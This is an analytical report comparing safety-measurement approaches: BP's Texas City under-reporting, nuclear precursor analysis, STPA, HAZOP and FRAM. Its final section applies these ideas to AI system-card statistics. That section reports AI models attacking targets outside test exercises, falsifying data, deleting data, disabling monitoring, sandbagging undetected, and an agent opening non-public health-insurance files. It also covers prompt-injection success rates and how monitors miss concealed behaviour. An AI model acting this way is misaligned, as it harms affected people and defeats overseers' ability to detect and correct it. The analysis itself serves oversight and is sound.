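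The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed as a major risk that the site was not reporting all incidents because staff feared the consequences. The previous year, the head of the refinery had stepped up punishment for breaking rules to create what he called a "culture of discipline". The policy was supposed to spare people who made honest mistakes, but in a survey that winter some employees said they felt blamed when they got hurt. Workers therefore had a good reason not to report minor injuries or near misses. The Panel concluded that BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses at its American refineries.

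The way the refinery classified releases greatly affected what managers knew about the stack. Of the eight earlier releases, the refinery recorded five as environmental releases and three in no database. It investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. This may not have been deliberate. BP required its refineries to report spills above thresholds taken from environmental rules, so a clerk could correctly file a release of flammable vapour without the people responsible for preventing explosions learning of it.

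Reports also lost information as they moved up the company. Refineries sent their safety reports to staff who merged them for senior managers, who merged them again for the chief executive. The 2004 report to the chief executive described real advances in safety but left out that year's three major incidents and three deaths at Texas City.

A bonus can have a large effect on the figure it is tied to. The refinery listed the repairs and changes it needed to make after each audit, hazard review or incident investigation. By its own count, it completed 95 per cent of these process safety tasks in 2002. BP removed the completion rate from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the rate had fallen to 79 per cent, against a target of 90. The process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula.

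Putting the measure back may not be enough, because staff at the refinery also had a habit of signing off work that nobody had done. Before the explosion, they had marked unfinished steps in the start-up procedure as complete and had certified an out-of-date version of the procedure as current. The 95 per cent may therefore have included tasks that were complete only on paper. Somebody would have had to inspect a sample of the repairs to find out.

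### Counting near misses

Defenders of counting can answer most of this by changing what they count. The imaginary refinery had no explosions for three years, but its operators missed 10 dangerous situations in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. Recording every time a layer let something through would have given the company plenty of warning.

The American nuclear industry has done something like this for decades. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that could have led to a serious accident. The programme's first major report, in 1982, covered events at American plants from 1969 to 1979.

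Analysts in the programme count events and also rank each one by one of two probabilities, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The first is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the reactor core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. The second is the increase in the probability of core damage, which suits cases where equipment was out of order for a while but was not needed during that time.

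Suppose that in the refinery's first year a situation gets past the operator and the automatic shutdown, and the relief valves stop it. Once the first two layers have missed it, the chance of an explosion is the valves' miss rate, 1 per cent. If a situation gets past only the operator, the shutdown and the valves would both have to miss it for an explosion to occur, so the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The first event deserves 100 times as much attention as the second, though each counts as one entry in a simple list of near misses.

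For the second calculation, suppose the relief valves are out of service for a month. About 83 dangerous situations arise in a month, and one in 10,000 of them gets past the first two layers. The month therefore adds about 0.008 expected explosions, the same as in eight ordinary years. If no situation reaches the valves that month, the accident count will still be zero.

Plant operators must report certain kinds of event to the NRC. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 such reports in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 of them at the first stage and examined the other 24 as potential precursors.

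If the refinery's analysts used this method while all three layers were weakening, and still assumed that the relief valves missed only 1 per cent, they would expect these results:

| Year | Situations the operator misses | Situations that also get past the shutdown system | Explosions the analysts would expect | True expected explosions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
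| 3 | 40 | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 80 | 6.4 | 0.064 | 0.512 |

If the operator's miss rate had not changed, 20 or more misses in the second year would happen by chance only about once in 300 such years, so the count would give the company a strong signal two years before the risk became severe. By the third year, the analysts would estimate the risk at a quarter of its true value because they would not have noticed that the valves were getting worse too. Their estimate would still have risen sixteenfold, which should be enough to prompt an inspection of the valves.

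Suppose instead that only the relief valves deteriorate, from a miss rate of 1 per cent to 64 per cent. The true risk again becomes 64 times higher, but the operator still misses ten situations a year, and a situation still reaches the valves only about once in ten years. Ordinary operation tests the last layer least, so its decline is the hardest to see in records of near misses.

Failure counts can also miss shared causes, which disable several layers at once. If one situation in 10,000 defeats all three layers together, the refinery can expect an explosion every ten years instead of every 1,000. Near misses don't reveal this risk, because the second and third layers never stop such a situation. NRC analysts allow for shared causes when a lapse has already come to light, which helps if the cause sometimes disables only part of the protection, but not if its effects have never been observed.

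Somebody also has to recognise the precursor. Shell had one at Nanhai and recorded it as a problem with hydrogen. At Texas City, the site's hazard analysis had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible. An analyst could have treated every start-up with an overfull tower as a precursor, but a model that left out overfilling would have given each one a zero conditional probability of an accident.

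The NRC's programme can draw on data from many more plants than a single company can. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main purpose has always been to measure risk across all operating plants, not at individual ones. At one refinery like the imaginary one, a situation would get past two layers about once a decade. Across 100 such refineries, this would happen about ten times a year, which is enough to follow a trend. But a decline at a single site can still be hard to detect in the pooled figure. If one of the 100 refineries reached its third year of decline while the others stayed the same, the yearly total would rise from 10 to 11.5, and chance alone often produces a larger change.

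### Which accidents suit counting

Rasmussen sorts hazards by how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does, and argues that each class needs a different kind of management.

Occupational accidents are frequent and small. A large employer has enough of them each year to measure its safety directly, from injuries and lost working time, and to see whether a change has helped. BP's injury rate was a reasonable measure of safety from slips and falls.

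Train collisions, hotel fires and aircraft crashes are rarer and do more damage. In these fields, people have improved safety mainly by studying the latest major accident and adding defences to prevent a repeat. Managers then have to monitor those defences. Accident counts are still somewhat informative, but people learn more from investigating each accident than from counting it.

A nuclear meltdown or a runaway reaction at a chemical plant can do so much harm that society will not wait for a record of accidents to accumulate. Designers must predict how such an accident could happen and install several independent defences against it. The calculated risk is acceptable only if each defence performs as well as the designers assumed, so Rasmussen says that staff should be judged against those assumptions. Past accidents are too few to provide a standard. He also complains that companies have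 mostly written their risk analyses to get a new plant approved, not to help run it afterwards. He wants them to state the assumptions explicitly and keep updating the analysis with data from operation and maintenance.

A workplace usually contains several classes of hazard. A refinery has both ladders and distillation towers, and an explosion like the one at Texas City probably belongs between Rasmussen's second and third groups. BP judged the whole site by a measure suited to hazards like ladders.

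Rasmussen's approach to the rarest accidents depends on checking each defence separately, because the defences will never fail together often enough to measure. The operator in the imaginary refinery can realistically be checked this way, since he or she faces 1,000 dangerous situations a year. The relief valves are needed only once in ten years, so the company will learn their true miss rate in time only if it tests them deliberately.

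## What the control approach gets wrong

A control analysis of the chemical plant could find the bypassed valve, but it could also give the owners a list of hundreds of possible problems without showing which to fix first. The list might still leave out the problem that causes the accident.

### No probabilities, so no ranking

Suppose an STPA of the plant identifies 200 scenarios, and the owners can pay for ten changes this year. The analysis shows how each scenario could lead to a release but not which ones are likely. Ranking by severity helps little, because most of the scenarios end in the same toxic release. The owners have to choose by judgement or by price, and they cannot show that their ten changes reduced risk more than another ten would have.

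Real projects face the same difficulty. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, mention the space shuttle's many waivers and say that deciding which open problems should come first is itself difficult. They are criticising researchers who tell organisations to put safety first without explaining how to weigh it against other goals, but STPA leaves much of that question open too. They also say that organisations' safety should be compared by calculating accident rates, so even supporters of the control approach need counts for some purposes.

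Leveson's best reply is that early in a design, a team may be able to afford every change STPA suggests, so it has no need to rank them. Leveson contrasts this with safety work done after the design. An official review of the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod in Afghanistan concluded that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for unsafe features. Her reply is much weaker for a plant that has run for 20 years, where almost every change requires a shutdown and competes for the same budget.

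### Different diagrams and missing scenarios

Two analysts may draw different control structures for the same plant. One might stop at the plant manager, while the other includes the regulator and the catalyst supplier. The first analyst would never ask what the supplier should have told the plant, which was an important question at Moerdijk. Leveson defends the approach by arguing that a shared diagram gives software engineers, equipment specialists and experts on human behaviour something to discuss. They may then notice a missing arrow, provided one of them knows about the relationship it should represent.

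A more formal procedure can reduce this dependence on individual analysts. Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives STPA a mathematical structure so that a computer can do part of the analysis. The analyst lists the conditions that could make a command dangerous, and the computer generates every combination of them.

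For the train doors, the conditions might be whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, whether the doorway is clear and whether there is an emergency. Four yes-or-no conditions give 2⁴, or 16, combinations. For each one, the analyst decides whether opening the doors would be dangerous and whether keeping them shut would be. This ensures that the analyst considers a train stopped away from a platform with a fire on board. But if nobody listed whether the rail beside the train still carries current, the analyst could assess all 16 combinations and still let passengers step onto a live rail.

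Dulac and colleagues concede that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but point out that they often don't need to. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. This is a good answer where one measure works against many causes. But the designer still has to assume how bad the emergency could be, and a wrong assumption can leave the lifeboat too small, as the relief valves were at Moerdijk.

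### The fertiliser-plant comparison

Chemical companies mostly use an older method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if conditions departed from the design, such as no flow, too much heat or reverse flow. HAZOP therefore covers more than failures, and Leveson calls it very powerful.

She says that there have been very few scientific comparisons of HAZOP and STPA, and considers one by Kamran Jamal and colleagues (2022) the best. They studied a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience examined the system and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, and the team had not identified one of the contributing causes, a missing requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when a reactor called the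 methanator shut down.

A separate team then applied STPA to the same system. Its members did not know about the fire and could use only information from before the plant began operating. They identified the causes of the incident and the corrections the plant had needed. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half as long on the work, and knew the plant less well.

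A plausible explanation for the result is that HAZOP analysts look for departures from what the designers intended, so they can easily miss a mistake in the intention itself. If the designers never meant a valve to close, an open valve is not a deviation. STPA analysts instead ask when a missing command would be dangerous. According to the comparison, the HAZOP team also gave too little attention to missing feedback, conflicting commands and operators' mistaken beliefs about the automation.

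However, HAZOP could hardly have won this comparison, because its team had already missed a cause of the incident used to judge both methods. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and each method finds 80 of them independently of the other. HAZOP would miss 20, and STPA would find 16 of those. In a study limited to those 20, STPA would score 16 and HAZOP zero, even though the methods are equally good. A second HAZOP team, also unaware of the fire, would have helped show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from having new people look at the plant.

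The study covers only one plant. The STPA team could ask questions about the system, and someone who knew about the fire might have hinted at it in their answers. Leveson gives the number of actions from the HAZOP but not from the STPA, so it is unclear how many unnecessary changes the STPA team proposed. She invented STPA, and the study's author list appears to include John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with her.

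Leveson complains that other published comparisons often set HAZOP experts against people who are new to STPA, or use very simple systems. The criticism is fair, but it also suggests that an ordinary company may not get the results that specialists do. Both teams in the fertiliser study included people with more than ten years' experience of their method.

Researchers outside MIT have also compared the methods. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) applied both to automated equipment for moving containers. A comparison that does not start from an accident can avoid the bias of choosing a case that favours one method. But without a known accident, it is harder to tell whether the longer list of hazards contains more real dangers or more false alarms. Researchers could address both problems by planting known flaws in a design and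 having several teams per method analyse it.

### When the diagram goes out of date

Analysts usually draw a control structure from documents and interviews, so it shows how the work was supposed to happen when they drew it. The plant's diagram could show two working valves for years after the operators began to bypass one. An old diagram can therefore miss erosion, just as an incident count can.

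Leveson replies that a hazard analysis also contains the assumptions behind the design, and that a company can check whether they still hold. At Moerdijk, a check for changes in the catalyst would have given Shell a reason to repeat its 1977 test. But such checks only cover assumptions that somebody has recognised. Operators who bypass a valve may never have seen the analysis, and the analysts may not have thought to write down that both valves would stay in use.

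The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to describe work as people do it. An analyst watches and interviews them, then divides the work into activities called functions. Each function has six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example: testing a shut-off valve |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity or what it acts on | A work order |
| Output | The result | Confirmation that the valve closes |
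| Precondition | What must be true first | Operators have isolated the line |
| Resource | What the activity needs or uses up | A technician and test equipment |
| Control | What guides the activity | The test procedure |
| Time | When it must happen or how long it takes | Two hours, before the restart |

The analyst connects two functions when the output of one is an aspect of the other. For example, confirmation that the valve closes is a precondition for restarting the plant. The analyst then asks how each output normally varies, such as by coming late or being less precise than usual, and how this affects later functions.

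Suppose the plant's schedule allows three hours between isolating the line and restarting it. Operators sometimes isolate the line an hour late because they are busy elsewhere, and the shift manager sometimes restarts it an hour early to meet an urgent order. Either change alone leaves the two hours needed for the test. If both happen on the same day, the technician has one hour and may shorten the test. If the valve then works, the shortened test may become a habit. Hollnagel calls it "resonance" when ordinary variations reinforce one another in this way. A possible remedy is to make the restart depend on a completed test rather than the clock.

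An incident report would probably leave all of this out, because the operators, the manager and the technician each made a reasonable adjustment. But FRAM has no complete list of scenarios either. Ten functions with one output each have 450 possible connections (10 × 9 × 5), because each output could connect to any of five aspects of the other nine functions. The analyst has to judge which connections matter, and FRAM does not give a probability for any of them.

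FRAM also depends on observing ordinary work, which takes time, and technicians may do the full test when somebody is watching. The finished model also goes out of date, so a company that wants to detect gradual change has to keep repeating the observations.

A harder limitation is that FRAM assumes people adjust their work in good faith. Someone deliberately evading the controls can behave normally in front of the analyst. STPA suits this case better because, as Leveson notes, its scenarios can include deliberate causes as well as accidental ones. A command to open the train doors between stations is dangerous whether it comes from a software error or an intruder. But an intruder can search for a scenario the analysts missed, so gaps in their list are more serious.

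### Are some accidents inevitable?

New controls can cause accidents. Engineers installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an additional safety feature. In 1966, it broke off and stopped coolant from reaching the core, which partly melted.

The sociologist Charles Perrow uses cases like this in his theory of normal accidents, which he developed after Three Mile Island. He calls a system *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways that people do not expect or cannot immediately understand. A system is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part quickly affects the others. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Extra safety devices add to the complexity, so he concludes that people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

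Dulac and colleagues accept much of this diagnosis but reply that backups and protective devices are not the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two connectors so that they only fit together the right way. Changes like these often make a system simpler.

This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but it does not show that companies will choose the simpler design. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more or run more efficiently. The pressures in Rasmussen's model also push companies towards such systems. How much risk to accept is partly a moral and political question, so engineers can inform the decision but cannot settle it. Perrow's pessimism is therefore more convincing as a prediction about what organisations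 will choose than as a claim about what engineers can design.

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work with few accidents. Their cases included two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attributed the good records to agreement on safety and performance goals, a culture of reliability, learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive use of backups.

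Roberts suggested that an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that this definition excludes almost nobody. If a catastrophe is possible at any second, an organisation has 86,400 chances a day to have one, so it could have one every day and still meet the definition.

Dulac and colleagues also argue that these organisations do not refute Perrow, because their work was neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Anyone can check the sectors and the spacing without looking at the accident record, so the argument does not depend on calling any safe system loosely coupled.

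The space shuttle lacked these advantages. Foam had been coming off its fuel tank for two decades, and engineers did not fully understand why. A better culture would not by itself have told them, but it could still affect whether managers listened to the engineers who were worried. Dulac and colleagues think the researchers make difficult engineering and management decisions sound too simple, though they do not dismiss such organisational qualities. They have less evidence for their suggestion that war makes carriers less safe, since they cite two accidents and found no statistics comparing carrier operations in war and peace.

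Hollnagel takes the study of successful work further. He calls the usual aim of having as few things as possible go wrong Safety-I, and proposes an alternative, Safety-II, which aims to have as many things as possible go right. He argues that accidents and successes both come from the adjustments people make in everyday work, so safety managers should study that work. If a job goes wrong once in 10,000 times, the other 9,999 offer much more to observe. Leveson has objected that his account of Safety-I does not describe what system safety engineers have done for decades.

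A larger difficulty is deciding what counts as going right. Dulac and colleagues point out that employees can reliably meet production goals while making the system less safe. Most of Texas City's earlier start-ups had overfilled the tower, so an observer who counted them as successes would have learned the wrong lesson. To see the danger, the observer needed to know the tower's safe fill level, which is the kind of limit a control analysis tries to establish. Observation could then show whether operators stayed within it.

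### Adding numbers to a control analysis

Engineers do not have to choose between control analysis and probability. They can use STPA or FRAM to look for scenarios and then calculate the risk of those for which they have data. At the plant with two shut-off valves, a shared cause made both valves fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Suppose an inspector now makes 100 unannounced visits and finds one valve bypassed on five of them. The other valve still fails once in 1,000 demands, so the chance of a release in a pressure surge becomes:

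0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000145

This is about once in 6,900 surges, a 45 per cent increase in risk. With only 100 visits, the true share of time the valve is bypassed could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, and at 11 per cent the risk would be about twice the original figure. The calculation also assumes that bypasses and surges are unrelated. If operators are more likely to bypass the valve when the pressure is unsteady, the risk is higher still.

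The HAZOP team at the fertiliser plant added a method similar to layers of protection analysis, in which engineers roughly estimate each protective layer's chance of failure, often to the nearest power of ten. Engineers could do the same with STPA scenarios. This would help them choose ten changes from a list of 200, although they would still have to check whether one cause could defeat several layers.

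When a scenario has no useful data, a manager can calculate how likely it would have to be for a repair to be worth its cost. Suppose larger relief valves cost €200,000 and would prevent an explosion costing €50 million. On money alone, the valves are worth buying if the chance of that explosion during their working life is greater than 200,000 ÷ 50,000,000, or one in 250. Including the value of lives saved would lower this threshold.

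The manager only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below one in 250. Shell's two earlier runaway reactions would have made a lower figure hard to defend. If nobody can make even this judgement, the analyst should list the scenario beside the calculated total, so that readers do not assume its probability is zero.

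## What AI developers count, and what the counts can show

When a frontier AI developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests that its staff and outside evaluators ran and what they found. Many of the results are rates, like the number of times a valve sticks in 1,000 demands. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both came out in September 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 9 and November 17, respectively.

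Developers report six main kinds of figure. The first five examples come from the Astra card:

| Kind of figure | Example | What it estimates | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer and refusal rates | Astra refused 97.3% of hostile prompts about high-risk biology | How often the model refuses requests like these | Users' requests resemble the test prompts |
| Attack success rates | 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | How often attackers get through | Real attackers are no more skilled or persistent |
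| Misbehaviour rates | 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | How often the model oversteps its instructions | The model behaves as it would in use, and the monitor notices |
| Capability thresholds | 90% on laboratory questions, against a threshold of 80% | Whether the model could help with something dangerous | The model tries its best |
| Monitoring coverage | All use of tools, except through one interface | How much activity a monitor can examine | The monitor recognises what it sees |
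| Incidents | Breaches during tests | How often harm or a loss of control has occurred | Somebody finds the incidents promptly |

### Zero violations in 10,000 trials

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials of a new model and finds no violations of its rules. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, or 30,000 violations in 100 million uses. A model that broke the rules once in 10,000 uses would have a 37 per cent chance of passing every trial. To support a claim of fewer than 100 violations in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials.

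Some of OpenAI's zeros come from much smaller tests. On 29 September it launched "dots", agents that run on Astra and work for long periods without supervision. It gave dots misleading hints in 151 tasks and observed no misaligned behaviour, which is compatible with a misalignment rate of up to 2 per cent. In another test, OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through a task. The dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 16 per cent.

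These bounds also assume independent trials. In a larger test, OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which a dot received 500 emails. An attacking model had written 166 of them to make the dot leak information or divert payments, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If every attack was an independent trial, a single malicious email in an ordinary inbox has less than a 0.018 per cent chance of success. But a third of the emails in each simulation were malicious, which may have made the dot more cautious than it would be with an ordinary inbox. If only the first attack in each simulation counts as a trial, there were 100 trials and the upper bound is 3 per cent.

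A success rate over a few attempts also doesn't show how much risk further attempts would add. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's figure is consistent with two possibilities. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 100 attempts would raise it to 45 per cent. If Astra is weak in about one scenario in 12 and sound in the others, further attempts would add very little.

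Every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, much as two valves from one manufacturer can share a design flaw. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some "universal jailbreaks", which are attacks that work on many forbidden requests. Once attackers find one, they can reuse it, so the attack success rate in use could rise far above the rate in testing even if nobody changes the model.

### How closely tests resemble use

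The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the institute's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. Because this change of wording reduced the rate thirtyfold, a developer also needs to know how customers word their instructions to predict the rate in use.

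OpenAI ran a related test of its own, which it designed after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. It gave models extremely difficult security problems and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra in none. Astra did attack outside targets in the institute's exercises, so the zero doesn't show that it had stopped attacking unauthorised targets. OpenAI treats the zero as limited evidence about other tasks, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

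Tests can also overstate the danger. OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The OpenAI test that came closest to ordinary use began with 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation, had Astra produce the final turn, and used another model to simulate the software tools. A monitor flagged 34 results as serious, a category that includes deleting stored data without permission and disabling monitoring systems. The rate was 0.063 per cent, with a plausible range of about 0.04 to 0.09 per cent given the small number of flags. OpenAI calls the prevalence very low, but at that rate 100 million such tasks would produce about 63,000 serious flags.

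The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would have meant it could not tell them apart. This realism supports using the figure for OpenAI's own coding work, but other customers have different tasks and habits, and OpenAI advises against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

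The figure also applies to one model with one set of tools, and developers change the tools often. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and put it inside dots less than four weeks later. OpenAI then tested whether dots kept to the limits of each task in a long sequence. The monitor flagged moderate violations in 8.6 per cent of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent with ten tasks in between. If every task carried the same independent risk, the longer sequence should have produced about 14 per cent. The risk per task may therefore rise as the work goes on, although the gap could be chance. OpenAI found no severe violations, but tests that stopped after one task would have missed the increase in moderate ones.

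### Models that recognise tests

A valve cannot tell an inspection from a real surge in pressure. Models sometimes can, and evaluators look for signs of this in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such signs in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. The Astra card gives these rates:

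| Setting | Model | Runs with written signs of recognising a test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's scenarios, second-highest reasoning setting | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, second-highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
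| Real coding tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

Suppose a model recognises half of 10,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 5,000 then provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound doubles to 0.06 per cent. The loss is greater if the model mostly recognises the trials where it could do serious harm, because the thousands of harmless trials left could not show how it behaves when it has that opportunity.

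In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was short.

OpenAI can partly answer this concern. When it excluded the coding tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But this excludes only the cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Different measures of test recognition can also show opposite trends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that Anthropic found more written signs of it in that model than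 in its recent predecessors, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested a decrease.

A model can also cause harm because it wrongly believes it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether Astra attacked outside targets because it had correctly noticed that they were simulated. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then exceeded their instructions. In STAMP's terms, those models had a wrong process model. A developer who dismisses bad behaviour in a test because the model knew it was a test should also ask how often the model wrongly concludes that it is in one.

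### What the monitors miss

An AI monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. As with the software company's code reviewer, the lower count could mean either that Astra misbehaved about half as often or that the monitor caught about half as large a share of its misbehaviour.

There is some reason to worry about the monitor. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does, mostly because it is shorter. In one test, Astra's reasoning became even shorter when OpenAI told the model that a monitor would read it. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls fewer attempts combined with better concealment "exactly the scary combination".

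Even so, the fall in serious flags is probably real for behaviour that leaves a clear trace. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target, a monitor with access to its actions and reasoning caught every successful attack. Deleting data also leaves a record. The evidence is much weaker for deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of coding problems and hide it, the first layer of the company's production monitor caught 2.1 per cent of the cases.

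A monitor can therefore cover most traffic and still detect problems poorly. OpenAI applies its misalignment monitor to outside customers' use of tools with Astra, except through Chat Completions, an older interface where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, the monitor can check each one but cannot connect them into a complete sequence or stop the conversation automatically. It also runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. A developer who reported only the percentage of traffic covered would omit these limits.

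The graders may share blind spots with the models they grade. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that most of the evaluators in that card came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI likewise used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how realistic its simulated tasks were. Adding another grader from the same family would help little, just as adding a third identical valve does little to prevent failures with a shared cause.

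### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80 per cent, based on experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63 per cent, but it had declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, as a precaution, the score rose to 90 per cent, so whether Astra passed the threshold depended on how OpenAI scored refusals.

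The test also depends on the model doing its best. On another set of questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when OpenAI told it to underperform. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperforms by choice. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did.

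A threshold can also hide gradual growth. In a biology exercise, graders estimated how long people would have needed to reproduce the participants' work without the model. The estimate was 8.4 working days for Claude Opus 5.5 and 15 for Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic did not judge that Mythos 5.2 had crossed its second biological threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but wants Anthropic to specify what figure would have crossed the threshold. His request is reasonable, because if the company never names the figure, it can accept each modest increase on the grounds that the new result is close to the previous one, as the committees did with the greasing intervals on the MD-80.

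Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's September assessment of Opus 5.5, which was based partly on the absence of a sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of development. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, later estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3. METR was estimating the effect of an internal model other than Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considers close to Mythos 5.2 in capability. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has passed a doubling.

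### Comparing versions

The counts are much better for comparing two models than for predicting harm. If a developer runs both models on the same tasks with the same monitor, many errors affect both results and partly cancel out. OpenAI's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for the other model. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons, so something else almost certainly explains Astra's lower count. The true rates in use could still be quite different from the measured ones.

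Comparisons also reveal regressions that an overall score would hide. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. At OpenAI, Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. A manager who looked only at the total would miss that increase, just as BP's injury rate hid the escapes of material at Texas City. Engineers can use these results to decide what to examine before they release the next version.

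Some comparisons are biased against older models. Astra refused 97.3 per cent of the hostile prompts about high-risk biology, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 per cent. OpenAI explains that attacking models had generated those prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly. The fertiliser-plant comparison had the same bias. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not just learned the patterns in one attacking model's prompts.

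Small changes to a test can also change its result. In early September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get around a safety reviewer's decision in 5 per cent of runs. Later that month, in what OpenAI calls a slightly updated version of the test, the rate for the same model was 7.3 per cent. OpenAI also replaces tests that recent models pass too easily with harder ones. This is sensible, but it prevents readers from following one rate across several years of system cards, and OpenAI advises against comparing scores across them. Detecting slow erosion requires a few tests that stay the same for years, even after they become too easy to be useful for ranking new models.

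### What an incident count would have read in June

Incidents avoid many of these problems because they happen in the real world, but somebody has to find them. Several from the spring of 2026 came to light months later:

| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | April | July |
| Breach during Google's tests | May | September |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September |

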